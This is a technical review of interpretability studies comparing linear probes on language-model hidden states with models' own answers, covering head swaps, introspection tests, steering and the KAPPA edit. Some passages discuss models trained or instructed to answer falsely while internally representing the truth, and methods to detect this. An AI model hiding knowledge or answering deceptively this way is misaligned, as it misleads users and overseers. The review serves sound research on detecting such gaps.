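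These are AUCs, so a threshold offset can't explain the gap. But in arithmetic the output often ranks the answers backwards. Reversing Bob's output on addition would give an AUC of 0.70, almost as good as the probe's. The probe's advantage is that we don't need to know when to reverse the ranking.

On capital cities, Bob's output beat every probe. Bob's false rule is to accept the largest city in a region, which is often the capital, so the rule still gives many correct answers.

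For Alice, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on those labels could have learned to predict either one. When Mallen and Belrose switched to Bob, probes on middle layers tended to predict the correct answer, while some on later layers predicted the model's answer. A probe's accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show which of the two it has learned.

The experiment shows that a model's middle layers can represent the truth while its output is false, but not that this happens without such training. The fine-tune was small and recent, and may only have added a false rule on top of knowledge the model already had. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on recurrent networks, an older kind of architecture. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on the same idea, but instead of using an external probe, it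 trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

### Swapping output heads between training checkpoints

A gap between a probe and the model's answers could also arise because the output head learns more slowly than the layers below it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, test this with a readout swap. They take a hidden state from one training checkpoint, t, and decode it with the output head of another, s:

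logits(t, s) = W_s h_t

Here h_t is the last hidden state after the final normalisation, and W_s is the unembedding matrix at checkpoint s. Since the hidden state stays the same, any change in the answer comes from the head.

Pythia, a family of models with many public checkpoints, gives a simple example. The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". At step 1,000 of training, Pythia-1B's own output head ranks "is" above "are", but the head from the end of training ranks "are" higher when applied to the same hidden state.

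Over 320 phrases of this kind, swapping in the final head raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. A successful swap shows that some head can decode the answer from the early state, but not that the original head was simply less developed. When He and colleagues rotated the final head to match the early one as closely as possible, which should preserve the arrangement of its rows, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The model can also shift scale between its final normalisation and its head during training without changing any output, but such a shift would affect a swap.

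The larger gap appears earlier in training. At step 512, about 0.4% of the way through, a probe on Pythia-6.9B correctly classified the subject as singular or plural 93% of the time, but the model's own head chose the right verb only 50% of the time. He and colleagues then tried the heads from all the other checkpoints except the last, and none did better than chance.

Picking the best of about 30 heads after seeing their scores normally exaggerates the result. With 320 phrases and independent errors, chance alone could bring the best of 30 useless heads to about 56%. This bias makes the conclusion here safer, because even the highest-scoring head failed. In a broader set of tasks, He and colleagues avoided the bias by choosing the head on half of the items and scoring it on the other half. The result at step 512 was 49%.

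A slow output head can't fully explain this gap, because heads from later in training, which had learned the task, also failed on the early states. But the study doesn't report the margin's AUC or fit a threshold, so it doesn't rule out a constant offset. A head that always scored "is" higher would also get exactly 50%, and swapping in another head with its own offset might not fix that. An offset clearly doesn't explain the results on some other sentences. On phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", Pythia-1B was right only 22% of the time at step 512. Always choosing the same verb would give 50%, so the model may have been matching the verb to the nearer noun.

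Pythia-6.9B's gap closed during training on three of eight tasks with two possible answers and remained at the end of training on the other five. The table shows results for the final Pythia-6.9B, with the probe's accuracy before training as a control. The best other head was chosen on separate items.

| Task | Probe before training | Probe | Model's own head | Best other head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
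| Verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Verb after "The author that admires the senators" | 73% | 100% | 75% | 79% |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 86% | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 86% | 100% | 45% | 66% |

The number tasks show why an untrained baseline matters. A probe on the untrained network was 86% accurate, probably because it could recognise individual numbers and learn roughly how large each one was from the labels. The trained probe's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the model compares the numbers. The result from the other checkpoint's head is more informative, because these labels were used only to choose the checkpoint. That head scored 19 points higher than the model's own head on the "greater" task.

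Swaps also improved ordinary next-word prediction early in training. Using the step-1,000 head on Pythia-1B's step-256 states cut the average loss by 1.50 nats. But only 2.3% of the test text was English, the main language of Pythia's training data. On English, the best swap cut the loss by only 0.048 nats.

Training small models (31 million parameters) that differed only in the head's learning rate gives stronger evidence that the head's own learning matters. The task was to predict how common the next word would be. The gap between the probe and the model's own predictions closed by step 2,048 with the slowest head and by step 1,024 with faster ones. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so a faster head affected when the models' predictions reflected what they had learned more than it affected their final performance.

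### A target that isn't in the text

In all the tests so far, the prompt contains enough information to work out the answer, so a probe might be computing part of the answer itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) use a target that can't be inferred from the text. They give the model nine numbered sentences and alter its hidden states while it reads one of them, by adding the same vector at every word. The model then has to say which sentence it was reading when its hidden states were altered. Since the words don't change, a classifier that saw only the text could do no better than one in nine, or 11.1%.

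The model was OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The table shows results for a large alteration at the first layer, with the probe applied to layer 24 at the position where the model answers.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could find the location long before the model could report it. But the probe was also right 37.2% of the time before the model had any training, compared with 11.3% when the probe learned from shuffled labels. In a separate test, Rubin and colleagues built three networks with random weights and removed the question from the prompt. When they made the alteration still larger, probes located it 31.5% of the time just after the sentences and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Without an alteration, the probes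 scored about 11%.

Decoding the location of an alteration isn't enough to show that a model is aware of it, because the location can also be decoded from a random network. Attention carries traces of the alteration forward whatever the weights are. Training clearly strengthened the signal in the main test, but the size of that effect is uncertain in the setting with no question, because the trained model's probes scored about 14% there even without an alteration. Rubin and colleagues couldn't explain why.

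The gap also depended on where they made the change. When they altered layer 6 of the released model instead of the first layer, the probe scored 83.1% and the model only 37.7%. They chose the main setting after looking at many others, partly because it gave the model its best score, so the 89.6% is a result under favourable conditions.

This study did not fit a threshold either. Each sentence was the target equally often, so a model that always named the same sentence would score 11.1%, which is what the early checkpoint scored. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that preferences among the labels could affect the answers. Fitting one constant per label would show whether the early checkpoint was already ranking the altered sentence higher than usual.

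### Where the designs agree

The table compares how well each study can locate the loss.

| Study | Likely reason the output is wrong | Measured the output's AUC? | Fitted a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues | The margins sit on the YES side | Yes | Yes |
| *Causal Tongue-Tie* | The facts contradict common sense | No | Only the disputed Platt fit |
| Mallen and Belrose | Fine-tuning taught the model false answers | Yes | No, but an AUC doesn't need one |
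| He and colleagues | The model is early in its training | No | No |
| Rubin and colleagues | The model is early in training, or the alteration is in a later layer | No | No |

All five studies found probes that did well on tasks where the model's own answers were at or near chance. A low score on a yes-or-no test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant information. Three of the studies either followed models through training or compared model sizes on tasks that didn't conflict with common sense. In these, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's often shrank as the models improved, though Pythia-6.9B still had a gap on five of eight tasks at the end of training.

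The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the loss happens before the output margin, which depends on the task. In a logic problem, nothing else in the prompt contradicts the verdict, and a capable model's margin ranks the cases almost as well as a probe does. For Bob's questions, the model has learned a competing answer from fine-tuning, and for the reversed facts about smoking, it has learned one from ordinary text. The margin can then follow the competing answer, and moving the threshold won't help. Early checkpoints haven't yet learned to turn the information into the right word, and whether a threshold would recover some of it is still untested.

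## Writing the probe's answer back into the model

A probe can find an answer in a hidden state even if the later layers don't use the direction the probe reads. To test whether they use it, the experimenter can run an intervention, which means editing the hidden state, running the remaining layers and checking whether the output changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together make a stronger test than either alone, because a model can represent a variable that has no effect on its choices.

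*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a case where the two tests give different results. A linear probe detected mistakes in a model's written reasoning with an AUC of 0.95, but four attempts to use that signal failed. One copied hidden states from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning, which made the text incoherent and cut accuracy to zero. The paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The copying attempt is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an edit that makes the text incoherent would hide any effect the signal had.

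### A constant push towards true answers

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it generates text. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it to make answers more truthful. They worked with attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. For each head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the best probe was 83.3% accurate. During generation, they changed the output of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes:

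new output = old output + α σ θ

Here θ is the head's "truthful" direction, σ is the spread of its outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength.

For Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, this raised TruthfulQA's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. When Li and colleagues fitted the method on LLaMA-7B with only 5% of the questions, the combined score rose less, by 13 points from 30.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised it by 19 points without changing the hidden states. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. On other benchmarks, vectors from TruthfulQA raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

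The most accurate probe doesn't necessarily give the best steering direction. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, steering along a random direction gave a combined score of 31.2%, steering along the probe's direction gave 34.8%, and steering along the difference between the average true and false states gave 42.3%. A probe gives less weight to directions in which the states vary for unrelated reasons. This helps it separate the classes, but it can also make the probe's direction diverge from the one in which true and false states differ most.

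*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found the same pattern in three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The direction that best separated true from false answers moved the model's answer margin only 21% to 64% as far as the difference in averages did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

The vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. If adding it makes the model more accurate, the question-specific information must come from the model's own computation. But adding a constant vector may also just make the model more cautious. On factual questions from PopQA, steering towards "unknown" made the three models abstain on 18% to 44% more of their uncertain errors. Even on questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of five samples, steering corrected only 3% to 11% of the errors, while a random vector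 corrected 6% to 9%.

### KAPPA: the smallest edit that changes the prediction

KAPPA computes a different edit for each question. Yoonah Park, Haesung Pyun and Yohan Jo introduced it in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They train two linear probes on the same layer. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. Each returns one score per option:

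s_know = W_know h + b_know

s_pred = W_pred h + b_pred

KAPPA looks for the new state h′ that is closest to h and makes the prediction probe return the scores that the knowledge probe gave:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to W_pred h′ + b_pred = s_know

Moving at right angles to the prediction probe's directions would lengthen the change without affecting the scores. The shortest change is therefore a combination of those directions, h′ = h + W_predᵀ c, where c holds one number per option. Substituting this into the constraint gives

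W_pred W_predᵀ c = s_know − s_pred

and solving for c gives the closed form:

h′ = h + W_predᵀ (W_pred W_predᵀ)⁻¹ (s_know − s_pred)

The inverse corrects for the lengths of the prediction directions and any overlap between them. It exists as long as none of the directions is a linear combination of the others.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and a positive score means YES. The prediction direction is (1, 0), the knowledge direction is (0, 1), and there are no constants. For the state (2, −1), the prediction score is 2, so the model is about to answer YES. The knowledge score is −1, so the knowledge probe's answer is NO. The scores differ by −3, and the edit is

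(2, −1) + (−3) × (1, 0) = (−1, −1)

The prediction score is now −1, which means NO, and the second number hasn't changed.

If the two directions overlap, the edit also changes the knowledge score. With a knowledge direction of (0.6, 0.8), the same state has a knowledge score of 0.4. The edit moves the state to (0.4, −1), which lowers the score to −0.56 and flips the probe's answer to NO. This should rarely matter in practice, because the two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular in the late layers that Park and colleagues edit.

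The main experiments multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when editing one layer and by 10 when editing several, instead of matching them exactly. In the first example, a multiplier of 30 would move the state to (−30, −1), a change of 32 instead of 3. The edit is still the smallest one that reaches the multiplied scores. One possible reason for needing such large multipliers is that the prediction probe's directions are good for reading the model's choice but inefficient for changing it.

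### How much the edit improves accuracy

Park and colleagues trained separate probes for each benchmark on that benchmark's questions and answers. They compared KAPPA with DoLa, which contrasts the outputs of different layers, and with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a constant vector. This vector is the average difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect options.

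The table shows accuracy in percent. The KAPPA column gives the range across edits to one, three and six layers. BBQ tests for social bias with three-option questions, and the version of GSM8K used here has four options.

| Model | Benchmark | Unedited | CAA | DoLa | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 55.6 | 65.6–73.5 | 76.3 |
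| Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ, age | 59.9 | 65.8 | 59.6 | 72.3–76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 68.8–76.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 32.6 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 34.6–36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 58.5 | 60.6–64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BBQ, age | 83.2 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 83.9–85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BBQ, religion | 79.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 80.1–80.5 | 80.3 |
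| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 47.8 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 49.1–49.6 | 50.3 |

On TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe scored about 20 points higher than Llama and Qwen did themselves. KAPPA's best setting closed 16.8 points of the 19.6-point gap for Llama, but only 5.3 of 21.3 for Qwen. Writing an answer back into a layer can therefore be hard even when a probe reads it easily.

For multiple-choice questions, returning the knowledge probe's answer directly is simpler than using KAPPA and nearly always at least as accurate. KAPPA would be more useful if it also improved free text.

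The comparison with CAA gives KAPPA an advantage, because CAA edited one layer at a fixed strength of 1, while KAPPA could edit up to six layers and used a large multiplier. With both limited to one layer, CAA did better than KAPPA on TruthfulQA in four of the five models tested, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Raising KAPPA's multiplier from 30 to 80 put it ahead in all five. The result depends on strength, so a fair test would tune it for both methods.

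On most knowledge benchmarks, the probe was about as accurate as the model, so writing its answer back could gain little. The probe's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the model's to 0.2 points above it on ARC-Challenge, PubMedQA, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU. Editing six layers of Llama lowered its accuracy on the social-science questions from 74.0% to 70.5%.

KAPPA can also make a model worse by copying the probe's mistakes. On GSM8K, Qwen3 14B was 63.5% accurate and its knowledge probe only 56.6%. KAPPA raised the agreement between the model's answers and the probe's from 63.5% to between 69.0% and 73.8%, and the model's accuracy fell to between 53.0% and 61.3%. Park and colleagues treat higher agreement as a sign that a model is using its knowledge better, but agreement rises whenever the edit works, even if the probe is wrong.

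Probes trained on one benchmark usually helped little on another, and some lowered agreement. The exceptions were mostly pairs of benchmarks that need similar skills. Probes from TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points, and probes from a set of language tasks raised it on GSM8K by 4.8 points.

To test free-text answers, they applied the multiple-choice probes to Qwen2.5 7B at every token. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, hardly changed on BBQ's age questions (89.7% to 89.9%) and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The TruthfulQA test set seems to contain 276 different questions, each repeated in eight option orders for the multiple-choice test. If the free-text test used the same questions, the TruthfulQA gain is seven more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

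The probe also captures little of the model's ability on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 7B solved 91.6% of the problems when it could write out its work, but its knowledge probe was right on only 50.3% of the multiple-choice version. The model apparently computes most of what it needs to solve these problems while it writes, or stores it where a linear probe on the prompt can't read it.

### Knowledge or a learned preference

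Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a mismatch between what a model encodes and what it predicts. Another explanation is that the knowledge probe learned each benchmark's answering conventions from its labels, and KAPPA passed them on to the model.

This explanation fits BBQ well. About half its questions don't give enough information to settle the answer, and for those the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option on only 13% of the age questions, while the probe chose it on 51%. If half the correct answers are "undetermined", Llama must have missed that option on at least 37% of the questions. Its total error rate was 40.1%, so these misses account for nearly all its errors.

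A probe could fix many of these errors by learning that "undetermined" is often correct. It might also learn when to choose it from surface cues such as length, because BBQ's unanswerable questions tend to be shorter, since they leave out the sentences that would settle the answer. Alternatively, Llama may have represented that a question was unanswerable and guessed anyway, which is closer to Park and colleagues' explanation. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

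The study lacks a calibrated baseline. It includes no classifier on the option logits and no fine-tuned model, so it can't show how much the labels would help without the intermediate layers. For BBQ, the simplest such baseline would add one fitted number to the logit of whichever letter marks the "undetermined" option. If that closed most of the gap, the main cause would be a misplaced threshold, as in the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues. If it didn't, comparing the probe with a retrained output head and a low-rank fine-tune would show whether the intermediate layer adds anything beyond the labels.

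A threshold for each letter is less likely to explain the results. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one that gave the most balanced choice of letters, and presented each question with its options in several orders. These precautions address a preference for "A", but not a preference for a kind of answer. On TruthfulQA, for instance, true answers may be worded more cautiously than false ones. A classifier given only the options would test whether they are.

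The paper offers several reasons to think that KAPPA does more than shift the answers:

- **The edit depends on the question.** This distinguishes KAPPA from a constant vector, but a preference for "undetermined" also produces different edits when the option moves from A to C. The edit carries whatever the knowledge probe learned.
- **The edit doesn't act directly on the answer letters.** The prediction probe's directions are about 65° to 70° from the output head's directions for those letters, while random ones would be almost at right angles. This rules out a simple swap of the letters' logits. But the prediction probe was trained to read which option the model will choose, so the edit may still mean "choose the second option" in a form that later layers convert into a letter.
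- **Some probes transfer between answer symbols.** TruthfulQA used the numbers 1 to 4 and BBQ's age questions the letters A to C, so the probes can't depend entirely on particular symbols. They could still depend on an option's position in the list, or on a preference for cautious answers that both benchmarks reward.

Park and colleagues also found that benchmarks with larger gaps had larger angles between the knowledge and prediction directions. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though the Qwen result wasn't statistically significant. We should expect some correlation, because two linear probes that usually give the same answer on the same hidden states tend to have similar weights. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the angle causes the errors.

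### Steering an answer before the reasoning begins

In KAPPA's main tests, the model answers immediately. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* whether a model's answer is already settled before it writes out its reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

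Their probe read the last token before the reasoning started and predicted the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. It used the difference between the average hidden states that preceded "yes" and "no" answers. Its AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The main exception was logical deduction, where the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, which suggests the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

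Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden state at every token after the prompt, to push the model towards the opposite answer on questions it had got right. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task, and the gap was especially large in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models. Strong random pushes often flipped about half the answers, as guessing would.

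The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one case, a model that had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi accepted it after steering, and justified this by writing that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that such well-chosen false premises show that the model could still reason. In other cases, however, the model stated true premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. When Cox and colleagues had a language model classify the steered answers, it found both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow in 108 of a random sample of 200. Damage to the model's reasoning may therefore explain many of the flips.

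The experiment also doesn't establish that the edit changed a decision made before the reasoning. The steering continued through the tokens where the model gave its final answer, so it could have changed that answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which could be tested by stopping the steering before the final answer.

The result didn't extend to GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model tested. On sentences that might contain anachronisms, its probe had an AUC above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect. The final answer in such models may depend more on the written reasoning, or this way of steering may not work on them.

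### Why influence isn't proof of use

Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model was using that direction before the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how steering can work along a direction the model wasn't using. For example, the first number in a hidden state might be 1 when the answer is YES and −1 when it is NO, but the later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0, so it carries no information about the answer, but the later layers would respond if an edit changed it.

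Giving a NO state, (−1, 0), the YES state's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) produces (0, 1). The output changes because the second number has changed, even though the model never used that number to answer. The diagonal direction passes both tests because it combines a number that tracks the answer with one that affects the output. Makelov and colleagues found this problem in the feed-forward parts of a model and argue that edits to the residual stream, where KAPPA works, are less prone to it.

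KAPPA has a simpler version of the problem, because it is designed to copy an answer from one set of directions to another. In the two-number example above, the edit would change YES to NO even if the later layers didn't use the second number at all. The same method could write in answers from an answer key, and accuracy would rise even if the model encoded none of them.

A useful control would therefore keep the prediction probe and replace the knowledge probe's scores with those of a text-only classifier of similar accuracy. If the model improved just as much, the result would show that KAPPA is good at writing answers into the model, but not that the answers came from the model's own knowledge.

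A larger effect doesn't solve this problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared copying a whole hidden state from one input to another with copying only a direction trained to change the answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one trained direction of the final state moved the answer to a film-review question three times as far as copying the entire state did. The rest of the state normally counteracts some of the change in the output, and training for a larger effect selects directions that avoid this. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect instead removed most of the excess. An edit scaled up by 30 could similarly have a larger effect than the model's own use of the information.

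Removing information gives better evidence that the model uses it, because removal tests whether the model's ordinary answer depends on that information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly small changes to it affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

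The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked highly in both, 13% to 27% of the answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between the shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Some gap is unsurprising, since they had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the output.

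The flips didn't make the answers more accurate. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. The model seems to use some of the features that the truth probe reads, but in this test they mainly pushed it towards answering "True", whether or not the statement was true.
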